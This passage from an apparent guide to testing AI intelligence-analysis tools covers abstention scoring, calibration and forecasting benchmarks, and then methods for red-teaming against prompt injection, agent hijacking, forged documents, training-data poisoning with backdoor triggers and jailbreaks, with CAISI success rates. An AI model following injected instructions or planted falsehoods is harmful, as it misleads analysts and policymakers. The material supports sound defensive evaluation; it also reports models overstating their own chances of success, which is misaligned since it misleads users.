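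The threshold should differ between tasks. A threshold of 0.5 may suit a search for leads, since the analyst will read the reports anyway. For a fact that goes into a minister's briefing without another check, an agency might decide that one error cancels out 19 right answers, which gives a threshold of 0.95. Managers should set the thresholds before they see any scores. Publishing the result at two or three thresholds is sensible, because nobody can be very confident that 0.75 is a better choice than 0.8. The exact choice hardly matters for the two tools above, because the cautious version scores higher at any threshold above about 0.43.

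Declining to answer also has drawbacks. The cautious version avoids 40 wrong answers but gives up 30 right ones, leaving analysts with 70 more questions to answer by hand. At 20 minutes each, that takes more than 23 hours. Analysts who often see "I cannot determine this" may stop asking or turn to a less cautious tool. Directive 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgments also applies here.

The agency can penalize this by deducting a small amount, c, for each question declined. With a penalty of k for a wrong answer, a tool should then answer whenever its chance of being right is above (k − c)/(1 + k). If k is 3 and c is 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The original tool would score about 0.55 and the cautious version 0.70. The deduction should not apply when the documents contain no answer, since declining is then correct. Most of the refusals by small models in the GeopoliticalQA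 tests came when the evidence was present, and an agency wants to discourage those refusals.

Testers should also check that the tool responds to the threshold. They can run the same questions with t set at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in the instructions. The tool should decline more often as t rises, and its accuracy on the questions it answers should stay above t. If it declines 20 questions at each setting, the instruction has no effect, and the agency will need another way to hold back doubtful answers. This test doesn't require the tool to state any probabilities.

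### News answers from public assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest human checks of sourced answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked about 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to a summary by Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, the main finding was that the assistants misrepresented news content in 45 percent of cases.

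The broadcasters' measure counted answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, so it was broader than that summary suggests. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had major inaccuracies. A test of accuracy alone would therefore have passed many answers that journalists considered seriously flawed.

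The 45 percent figure is an average across four assistants that search the open web, and their makers have since replaced the versions tested. A tool that searches a curated set of reports might do much better. News organisations also have an interest in showing that assistants handle their work badly. But having journalists mark answers about the news is a strength of the design, and an agency could copy it by asking the officers who wrote a report to check the claims that cite it.

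### From a cited draft to a verified product

Much less evidence has been published on intelligence tools. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 studies and examined 48 in detail. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often an open-source intelligence system hallucinated. The survey is a preprint, and because its studies were hand-picked, it may have missed others.

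That system combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, with retrieval from a purpose-built store. Its citation accuracy was 96 percent, its factual accuracy 92 percent and its hallucination rate 4 percent, and it failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks. Palmieri and colleagues treat the 4 percent as a best case, because the store was private and curated and nobody tried to mislead the system. Outsiders can't repeat the test. If a report has 20 citations and each independently has a 96 percent chance of being right, there is only a 44 percent chance that all 20 are right.

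Even a correctly cited claim can be false if its source is wrong. In one study the survey cites, about 9 percent of 1.96 million posts from 48 open-source intelligence communities on Twitter were misinformation.

Palmieri and colleagues distinguish drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. A model can already write text that looks like a report and includes citations. In verified intelligence, a reader can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence is justified, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and planted material. None of the systems in the survey fully met that standard.

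The survey's best evidence for the gap comes from cybersecurity. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o scored 91 percent and human experts averaged 72 percent. Another benchmark, CyberThreat-Eval, followed the work of real analysts by having models sort 488 articles, search 55 web addresses in depth and draft a report. The models sorted articles adequately, but none wrote acceptable reports when asked to work out who was behind a complex attack. Those models are now old, and a current one might do better.

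The survey also describes Verify-and-Edit, a partial remedy that splits a model's reasoning into claims, checks each against retrieved evidence and rewrites those that fail. It improved accuracy by 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points on two general question-answering tests. If an agency's tool checks itself this way, testers should use a different judge and different splitting rules, or the test will miss the same errors the tool does.

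An agency can measure how much correction its AI drafts need by keeping both the draft and the finished version of each text. An editor can compare the two and record how many claims the analyst deleted, reworded or gave a new source, and how many sources the analyst added. If the analyst deletes three claims from a 40-claim draft and gives new sources for five others, the editor records eight corrections. This count leaves out any errors the analyst missed.

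## Checking whether stated confidence matches results

An analyst with an hour to check a 40-claim draft cannot open every source and wants to know which claims to check first. A tool can help by giving a probability that each claim is correct, provided those probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be correct.

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its accuracy is 70 percent, whatever probabilities it gives its answers. If it gave every answer a probability of 70 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated, but an analyst couldn't tell from the probabilities which 30 answers were wrong. Telling them apart requires discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. A tool that gave 99 percent to the 70 right answers and 95 percent to the 30 wrong ones would discriminate perfectly but be badly overconfident.

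### Reliability diagrams and scores

Testers can check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group the tool's judgements by stated probability, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent, then plot each group's average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that proved right on the vertical axis. The points lie on the diagonal if the tool is perfectly calibrated and below it if the tool is overconfident in its answers. Forecasts also include probabilities under 50 percent, where overconfidence puts the points above the diagonal. For example, events given a 10 percent chance might happen 30 percent of the time.

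Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the average gap between stated and observed frequencies. Testers average the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its direction, and weight each group by its number of judgements.

Testers can calculate the Brier score without sorting judgements into groups. For each judgement, they subtract the outcome (1 if it proved right, 0 if not) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

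Suppose the tool stated 90 percent confidence in all 100 answers. Each of the 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 30 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, and dividing by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.25. The table compares this score with those for two other stated probabilities on the same answers.

| Probability attached to every answer | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
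|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25 | 20 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 20 points |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 |

A forecaster who always states 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses that score as the baseline for an unskilled forecaster. The tool was right 70 times out of 100, but it was so overconfident that it scored no better than this baseline.

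The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If a judgement has a true chance q of being right and the tool states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so a tool cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. In this example, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and stating 90 percent confidence makes the second term 0.2² = 0.04.

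A tool that discriminates can do better than 0.21. Suppose it attaches 90 percent to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50 percent to the other 50, of which 25 are right. It still gets 70 right in total, but its Brier score is 0.17. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) separates the parts of such a score with a formula from 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

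In this formula, calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of right answers. Here it is zero. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, or 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it depends only on the questions and outcomes being scored.

Because of that last term, Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only 5 percent of the events in a set happen, someone who writes "5 percent" every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* therefore compares each model with the score from always stating the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. A tool that discriminates well can also get a good Brier score while being overconfident, so *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on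 Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports calibration error as well.

Calibration error has its own weakness, because it depends on how testers group the answers. Suppose a tool attaches 82 percent to 50 answers and gets 46 right, then attaches 88 percent to another 50 and gets 39 right. In a single group from 80 to 90 percent, the average stated probability is 85 percent and 85 percent of the answers are right, so the error is zero. If testers split the group at 85 percent, each half is off by 10 points, and the overall error is 10 points. Very narrow groups can overstate the error because they may contain few answers. If a group has five answers marked 90 percent, the closest possible results are 80 and 100 percent right, so even a perfectly calibrated tool would show a gap of at least 10 points. Testers should fix the groups before they see the results and publish the number of answers in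 each.

### Scoring "likely" and "very likely"

Intelligence reports mostly express probability in words. Directive 203 lists these terms in two columns and gives each a probability range. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one column.

| Term | Alternative term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
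| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Testers can collect every judgement that a tool marked "very likely" and check whether between 80 and 95 percent of them proved true. If the tool used the term 40 times and 28 judgements were true, the share is 70 percent, and the tool should have written "likely". To calculate a Brier score, testers need a number for each term. The obvious choice is the middle of the range, which is 67.5 percent for "likely" and 87.5 percent for "very likely". The 40 judgements then score 0.24. They would score 0.22 with 80 percent, the most favourable number in the range, and 0.27 with 95 percent. Calculating all three scores is useful when two tools are close. Testers can also ask the tool for a number with each term and count how often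 the number falls outside the term's range.

The method works on human writing. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them to numbers. The analysts were well calibrated, though underconfident, and were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

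Some words can't be converted into probabilities. A decades-old CIA article, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials, who largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on "possible" or many verb forms. A sentence such as "the yard could reopen" gives no probability, and testers should count such sentences separately.

The probability of an event is also different from confidence in the evidence. A tool might write, "Velmark is very unlikely to launch a frigate this year. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one newspaper report." The first sentence gives the probability of a launch, and the second rates the evidence for that estimate. Directive 203 forbids putting both in one sentence because readers confuse them. Machine-learning papers add to the confusion by using "confidence" for the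 probability that an answer is right, so an analyst who sees "confidence: 90%" could reasonably take it to mean either one.

Outcomes can test only the probability. To test the confidence level, testers can weaken the evidence, for example by replacing the satellite image of Velmark with a second-hand account of the same cranes. The tool's confidence level should fall, even if its probability hardly changes. Testers should also check that the tool gives a reason for the level. According to the US National Intelligence University, the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

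### Getting a probability from a tool

The easiest method is to ask the tool how likely it is to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on programming tasks, where software can check the result. The researchers asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates still distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

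In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, earning a dollar per success and losing a dollar per failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that knew its own abilities perfectly would have earned 50 cents per task offered, and one that accepted everything would have earned nothing on average. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident through nine tasks and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the tasks and earned more, although it became no better at telling which ones it could do. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated estimates of success.

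In the third experiment, the models worked on longer software repairs and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. But the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, whose faulty tests may account for part of the measured overconfidence. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old, and programming differs greatly from intelligence analysis. An agency should still assume that its tool's stated probabilities are too high until its own tests show otherwise.

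Token probabilities, which the model calculates as it chooses each word or part of a word, are another source of confidence scores if the supplier provides them. They are easiest to use when the answer is a single word, such as "yes". In a longer answer, the model may divide its probability between phrases with much the same meaning, such as "the navy paid" and "the fleet covered the cost", so a low probability can reflect a choice of wording. The probability can also be high simply because the model is copying a passage, even a false one. Barkan and colleagues also mention methods that estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, but these require direct access to the model.

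Testers can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. If eight say that the navy paid, the estimated confidence is 80 percent. This works with any tool, but it costs ten times as much. It also measures consistency, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the search misses Report C every time, all ten answers may agree that the Velmark yard is open.

Combining the estimates of different systems may help more. Metaculus, a forecasting website, tried this in its spring 2026 contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, where a score of zero meant equal performance. The best single system scored −4.51, while groups of two to ten systems scored around −2. Larger groups did worse because they included weaker systems.

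A separately trained estimator is a small program that predicts whether a new answer will be right. Testers train it on several hundred of the tool's past answers, which they have marked right or wrong. It can use the stated probability, the type of question and the number of reports the search found. The simplest form, Platt scaling, only corrects the stated probability. It converts the probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability.

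The correction can make very high or very low probabilities less accurate. Platt scaling with a multiplier of about 0.39 and nothing added lowers 90 percent to 70, which would fix the tool in the first example. But it also lowers 99 percent to 85, even if the tool is right 99 percent of the time when it states 99. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* warns of this and adjusts the correction for each source of questions. Its forecasting system, of which the correction is one part, outscored leading rivals on 400 past questions.

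A correction of this kind can't improve discrimination, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order of confidence. An agency should collect stated probabilities, repeated answers and, where available, token probabilities for the same test questions, then keep whichever scores best on questions not used to fit the correction. The least expensive way to start is to ask the tool for a probability and correct it.

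### How well human analysts do

A tool's calibration is easier to judge when compared with that of people who do the same work, but intelligence organisations seldom measure their analysts' calibration. In the best public exception, *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, but the published reports left the numbers out. Two outside experts then determined what had happened.

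The forecasts were very good. About 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent, and the Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions. Events they rated likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they rated unlikely happened less often.

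Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple correction could remove most of this error. They moved 75 percent up to 90, 90 up to 100, and the low probabilities down in the same way. The typical gap between stated and observed frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.6. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. American analysts could not apply it fully because Directive 203's scale stops at 99 percent.

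An agency can't simply require its tool to match the Canadian analysts' Brier score of 0.074, because the analysts picked their own questions, and managers and colleagues reviewed their forecasts before the reports came out. The two researchers also scored only 39 percent of the 3,881 judgements. Many of the rest were not forecasts or depended on a condition. About a fifth of the forecasts with a number were too vague for a clear verdict, and about 16 percent of all forecasts had no number because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might". Counting those words as 50 percent raised the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good. For a fair comparison, an agency should give its tool and its analysts the same questions on the same day.

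### Language models on live forecasting tests

Several organisations now run such comparisons on public questions. ForecastBench asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't have been in their training data. It scores forecasts on a Brier Index, where a perfect forecast gets 100 percent and an uninformed guess gets 50 percent, according to Epoch AI. It compares the systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, the results for systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

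The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this estimate and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The institute itself admits that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

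Good Judgment also points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it had been shown. This matters to an intelligence agency because there are no market prices for questions such as one about a frigate at Velmark.

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having ten professionals compete each season. Its AI team scored −20.03 against them in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the summer score at −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, an AI won for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

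The best AI forecasters therefore perform about as well as the best human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. Many of them are specialised systems that combine several models with extensive searches, so their results don't apply to an agency's general-purpose tool. The rankings combine calibration with discrimination, so a high rank does not show that events a system rates as 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time.

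Intelligence customers often ask conditional questions, such as whether Velmark will launch a frigate if the navy's budget is cut. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

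### What to score while waiting for outcomes

Testers cannot score a forecast until its outcome is known. ForecastBench ranks a new system after 50 days, but it publishes early results once 225 questions based on public data have resolved, usually after about ten days. An agency whose questions have deadlines six months away will wait much longer for scores.

Some questions resolve quickly. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four current models on forecasts of 104 football matches over five weeks. The models chose the same most likely result in 92 percent of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. An agency could write its own short-term questions, such as whether a named ship will leave port by Friday. Good calibration on these questions would be encouraging, but wouldn't prove that the tool is well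 calibrated on forecasts a year ahead.

Testers can also use questions about past events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* asks each question as if on an earlier date. One question is whether British economic growth for a quarter would exceed 0.6 percent, set after the quarter had ended but before the figure was published. As with Li and colleagues' questions about the war in the Middle East, the model must not have trained on news from after the question's date or be able to search for it. On an agency's network, testers therefore have to filter the document store by the date each report was filed, not the date of the event it describes.

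Testers can find some errors before the outcome is known. If a tool gives a 40 percent chance of a launch by December and a 30 percent chance of one by the following June, its forecasts are inconsistent, because any launch by December is also a launch by June. Its probabilities for "the yard will reopen" and "the yard will not reopen" should add up to 100 percent. A tool can pass these checks and still be poorly calibrated, but testers can run them every week with little effort.

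Scoring forecasts as soon as they resolve can also mislead. Suppose a tool gives a 30 percent chance to each of 100 events that might happen by December, and 30 of them do, 15 before the end of June. The tool is perfectly calibrated. But a tester who, at the end of June, scores only the resolved forecasts will find that all 15 events happened and conclude that the tool's estimates were far too low. Testers should score all forecasts with the same deadline together, after it has passed.

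In the meantime, testers can also use the known-answer questions from accuracy testing to check the tool's confidence in facts and summaries. They only have to record the probability the tool gives with each answer.

### Sending doubtful answers to review

An agency can use these probabilities to decide which answers a person should check before anyone relies on them. Testers rank the marked answers from highest to lowest confidence. For each possible confidence threshold, they calculate the share of answers that would pass without review and the error rate among those answers, then plot one against the other as a curve.

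The table gives invented results for the 480 questions that the tool from earlier sections attempted, of which it got 50 wrong.

| Minimum confidence | Answers passed without review | Share passed | Errors passed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 192 | 40% | 2 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 288 | 60% | 6 | 2.1% |
| 80% | 384 | 80% | 16 | 4.2% |
| 60% | 432 | 90% | 29 | 6.7% |
| None | 480 | 100% | 50 | 10.4% |

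With a threshold of 90 percent, reviewers would check 192 answers, which contain 44 of the 50 errors. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 32 hours. Lowering the threshold to 80 percent would halve the work but let through ten more errors. Managers have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable for the task.

The curve depends on discrimination. If the tool's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, any 288 answers would contain about 30 errors, and the curve would be flat at 10.4 percent. Calibration hardly matters here, because if the tool inflated all its probabilities but kept the answers in the same order, the curve would not change and the agency would only need a higher threshold. The agency needs to take that threshold from its own curve, since with inflated probabilities a vendor's default of "90 percent" could let through far more errors than the agency expects.

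The agency should choose the threshold on one set of questions and check it on another, since the threshold that performs best on a small set may do so partly by chance. It should also draw separate curves for different tasks. The tool does much worse on conflicting reports than on fact-finding, so a threshold that suits the whole set may let through too many errors on conflicting reports.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers that pass, perhaps one in twenty, to catch confident mistakes. If 288 answers pass each week, the sample is about 14 answers. If 2.1 percent of passing answers are wrong, the sample will contain no errors in about three weeks out of four, so testers should combine several weeks of samples before they conclude that the threshold is working.

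## Testing against deliberate deception and manipulation

All the tests so far treat the tool's errors as accidents. They cover problems such as blurred scans, bad translations and reworded questions, which nobody designed to cause errors. Suppose one document in 200 has a layout that makes the tool lose a passage. The average error rate describes that problem well in ordinary reporting, but an opponent who discovers the layout can use it in every document he sends.

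An opponent can also practise before attacking. If the tool runs on a commercial model, a foreign intelligence service can probably rent the same model and try out hundreds of documents before it sends one. When the agency blocks a trick that works, the opponent looks for another. Ordinary noise, such as blurry scans, doesn't adapt to the agency's defences, so testers can measure its effects by sampling ordinary documents. To measure resistance to an opponent, they need someone who is actively trying to deceive the tool.

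### Three routes into the tool

The model receives its instructions and the retrieved passages as a single input, with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, which means placing text in a document so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a report on Velmark to keep the second fire out of every summary. If the tool is an agent that can also send messages or open files, the attacker may be able to make it do so, which security researchers call agent hijacking.

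A planted document, such as the forged report that names an insurance company as the payer for Velmark's repairs, contains false information but no instructions. The attack succeeds if the search finds the document and the model relies on it. Checking claims against their sources will not catch the error, because the forged report supports the claim.

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data, long before the agency buys the model. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, so an attacker can publish pages and hope that they are included. The aim may be to bias the model's answers on a subject, or to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. This tampering is harder to undo than a forged report in the document store, because staff can delete the report within minutes but can't remove what the model has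 learned from a web page.

### What to count, and the unattacked run

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's stated aim. Testers have to write down the aim before they start, and it should be specific enough to check, such as "keep the second fire out of the summary" rather than "confuse the tool".

Suppose testers plant a hidden instruction meant to keep the fire out of summaries, then request 200 summaries, and 40 of them (20 percent) omit it. When the testers repeat the 200 requests with the same documents minus the instruction, 12 summaries (6 percent) still omit the fire, because the search sometimes misses Report C even without an attack. The instruction therefore accounts for about 14 of the 20 percentage points. Every measure needs a control run without the attack, and the right control depends on the attack route.

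| Route | The attack succeeds if the tool... | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | does what the instruction asks | The same documents without the instruction |
| Planted document | repeats the falsehood as fact | A genuine document of similar length in place of the forged one |
| Poisoned training data | gives the planted answer or shows the planted behaviour | The same questions without the trigger phrase, or a model that did not learn from the poisoned data |

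Testers who plant false documents should report the share of falsehoods that the tool repeats as fact and the share that it flags as doubtful. Suppose they plant 100 forged reports, each containing one falsehood, and the tool repeats 28 of the falsehoods as fact and flags 15. When genuine reports replace the forgeries, the tool still makes three of the same false statements, perhaps because they are plausible guesses, such as that an insurer paid for fire damage. It also flags 12 of the genuine reports. The forgeries therefore caused about 25 of the 28 errors, and the tool flags forgeries only slightly more often than genuine reports.

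The testers should also record how often the search found the forged reports. If it found only 50 of the 100, the tool repeated more than half of the falsehoods that reached the model. A search that found more of them would then make the tool more dangerous, because more falsehoods would reach the model.

An attack can damage answers the attacker didn't target, so testers need to measure accuracy on ordinary questions during the attack. If the invented tool's accuracy falls from 86 to 81 percent after testers add 100 forged reports to the store, the forgeries may have deceived the tool, or the extra reports may have pushed useful passages out of the top ten, whatever they said. To see how much of the loss comes from crowding, testers can add 100 genuine but irrelevant reports instead. They also need to measure accuracy with the defences on and no attack, because a filter that rejects every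 odd-looking document will stop many attacks but will also reject Report C.

### Attacks written for one model

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, published an influential test of agent hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gave the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then came across data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks.

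The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff then joined the UK AI Security Institute in a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, where the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the office that uses a tool.

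CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately. Attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Data theft had a low success rate but would do great harm, while running a malicious program had a high success rate and could lead to further attacks. An agency should likewise record separate success rates for attacks that add a flattering adjective and attacks that reverse a conclusion.

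Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now about two years old, and these figures don't measure current models, but a later public competition shows that the problem persisted. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the first tests, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. This is unsurprising, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, and an attack that works once in 10,000 tries would probably succeed at least once in that many. For a buyer, the more useful findings are that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and that more capable models were not always safer.

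CAISI's comparison of 30 September 2025 tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The announcement gives that ratio without the underlying rates, which could be 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent. An agency would need the rates to decide whether even the safer model was safe enough.

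The same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This result matters less to an agency choosing an analysis tool, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, and the tool's users are the agency's own analysts.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the models from local copies instead of using their makers' services. This presumably applies only to the open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not release GPT-5 or Opus 4 for others to run. DeepSeek's own service might have filters that a local copy lacks. The commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so outside replication would be welcome. All the models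 compared are at least a year old.

CAISI's more recent *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) again shows how much a model's measured resistance depends on the attacks used. GLM-5.2 is an open model from another Chinese company. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios to find the best one for each combination of model, malicious task and document type. It then measured how often the chosen attacks succeeded on a separate set of scenarios. None of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2, and a buyer who saw only this result would have thought the model almost perfectly safe. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly writes new attacks for the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than other open models but fewer than the closed American models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This ranking is tentative because the second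 test covered only one malicious task and one document type.

Methods for such tests are still unsettled. In January 2026 CAISI (2026) asked the public how to measure the security of AI agents. The published rates also come from agents that can send email and run programs, which give attackers more targets than a tool that only reads and writes. That difference may not last, since the DIA is already adapting ChatDIA to work with agents.

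### How repeated attempts add up

An attack with a low success rate can still be a significant risk if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The table gives the chance of at least one success for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
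|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

The attacker may get the extra attempts without doing anything more. Once a planted document is in the store, every question that retrieves it is another attempt. If 50 analysts ask about Velmark in the same week and each question retrieves the document, the attacker gets 50 attempts.

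Real attempts to deceive a tool are not fully independent. Suppose one planted document in 50 always deceives the tool and the other 49 never do. The average success rate is again 2 percent, but an attacker gains nothing by resending one of the 49, while sending all 50 is certain to work. CAISI's results suggest a similar mix of effective and ineffective attacks. When its staff tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 percent for a single attempt to 80 percent for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had had a 57 percent chance, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once. Some attacks must therefore have had almost no chance of working, even when repeated many times.

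Testers should report attackers' success rate for a single attempt and for a fixed number of attempts, chosen to reflect how often an attacker could try before anyone noticed. They should count repeated trials of one document separately from trials of different documents.

Flagging suspected attacks matters because a failed attempt can expose the attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of being flagged, and that staff find and stop the attacker after the first flag. The chance that an attempt succeeds before one is flagged is at most 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17 percent, however many attempts the attacker plans. Without flags, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 64 percent. The benefit disappears if the tool flags so many genuine documents that staff stop checking the flags.

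### Falsehoods from the Pravda network

The best-studied case of planted documents on the open web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, an organisation that studies disinformation, suspect that the articles are meant for machines. Their article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls this "LLM grooming" but describes the intent only as potential.

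Audits of how chatbots handle the material have produced conflicting results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false stories 33 percent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The chatbots identified the falsehood in 48 percent of cases and gave an inconclusive answer in 18 percent (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

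The peer-reviewed *LLMs grooming or data voids* found far less. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and marked all 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, four of which used the site to support the falsehood.

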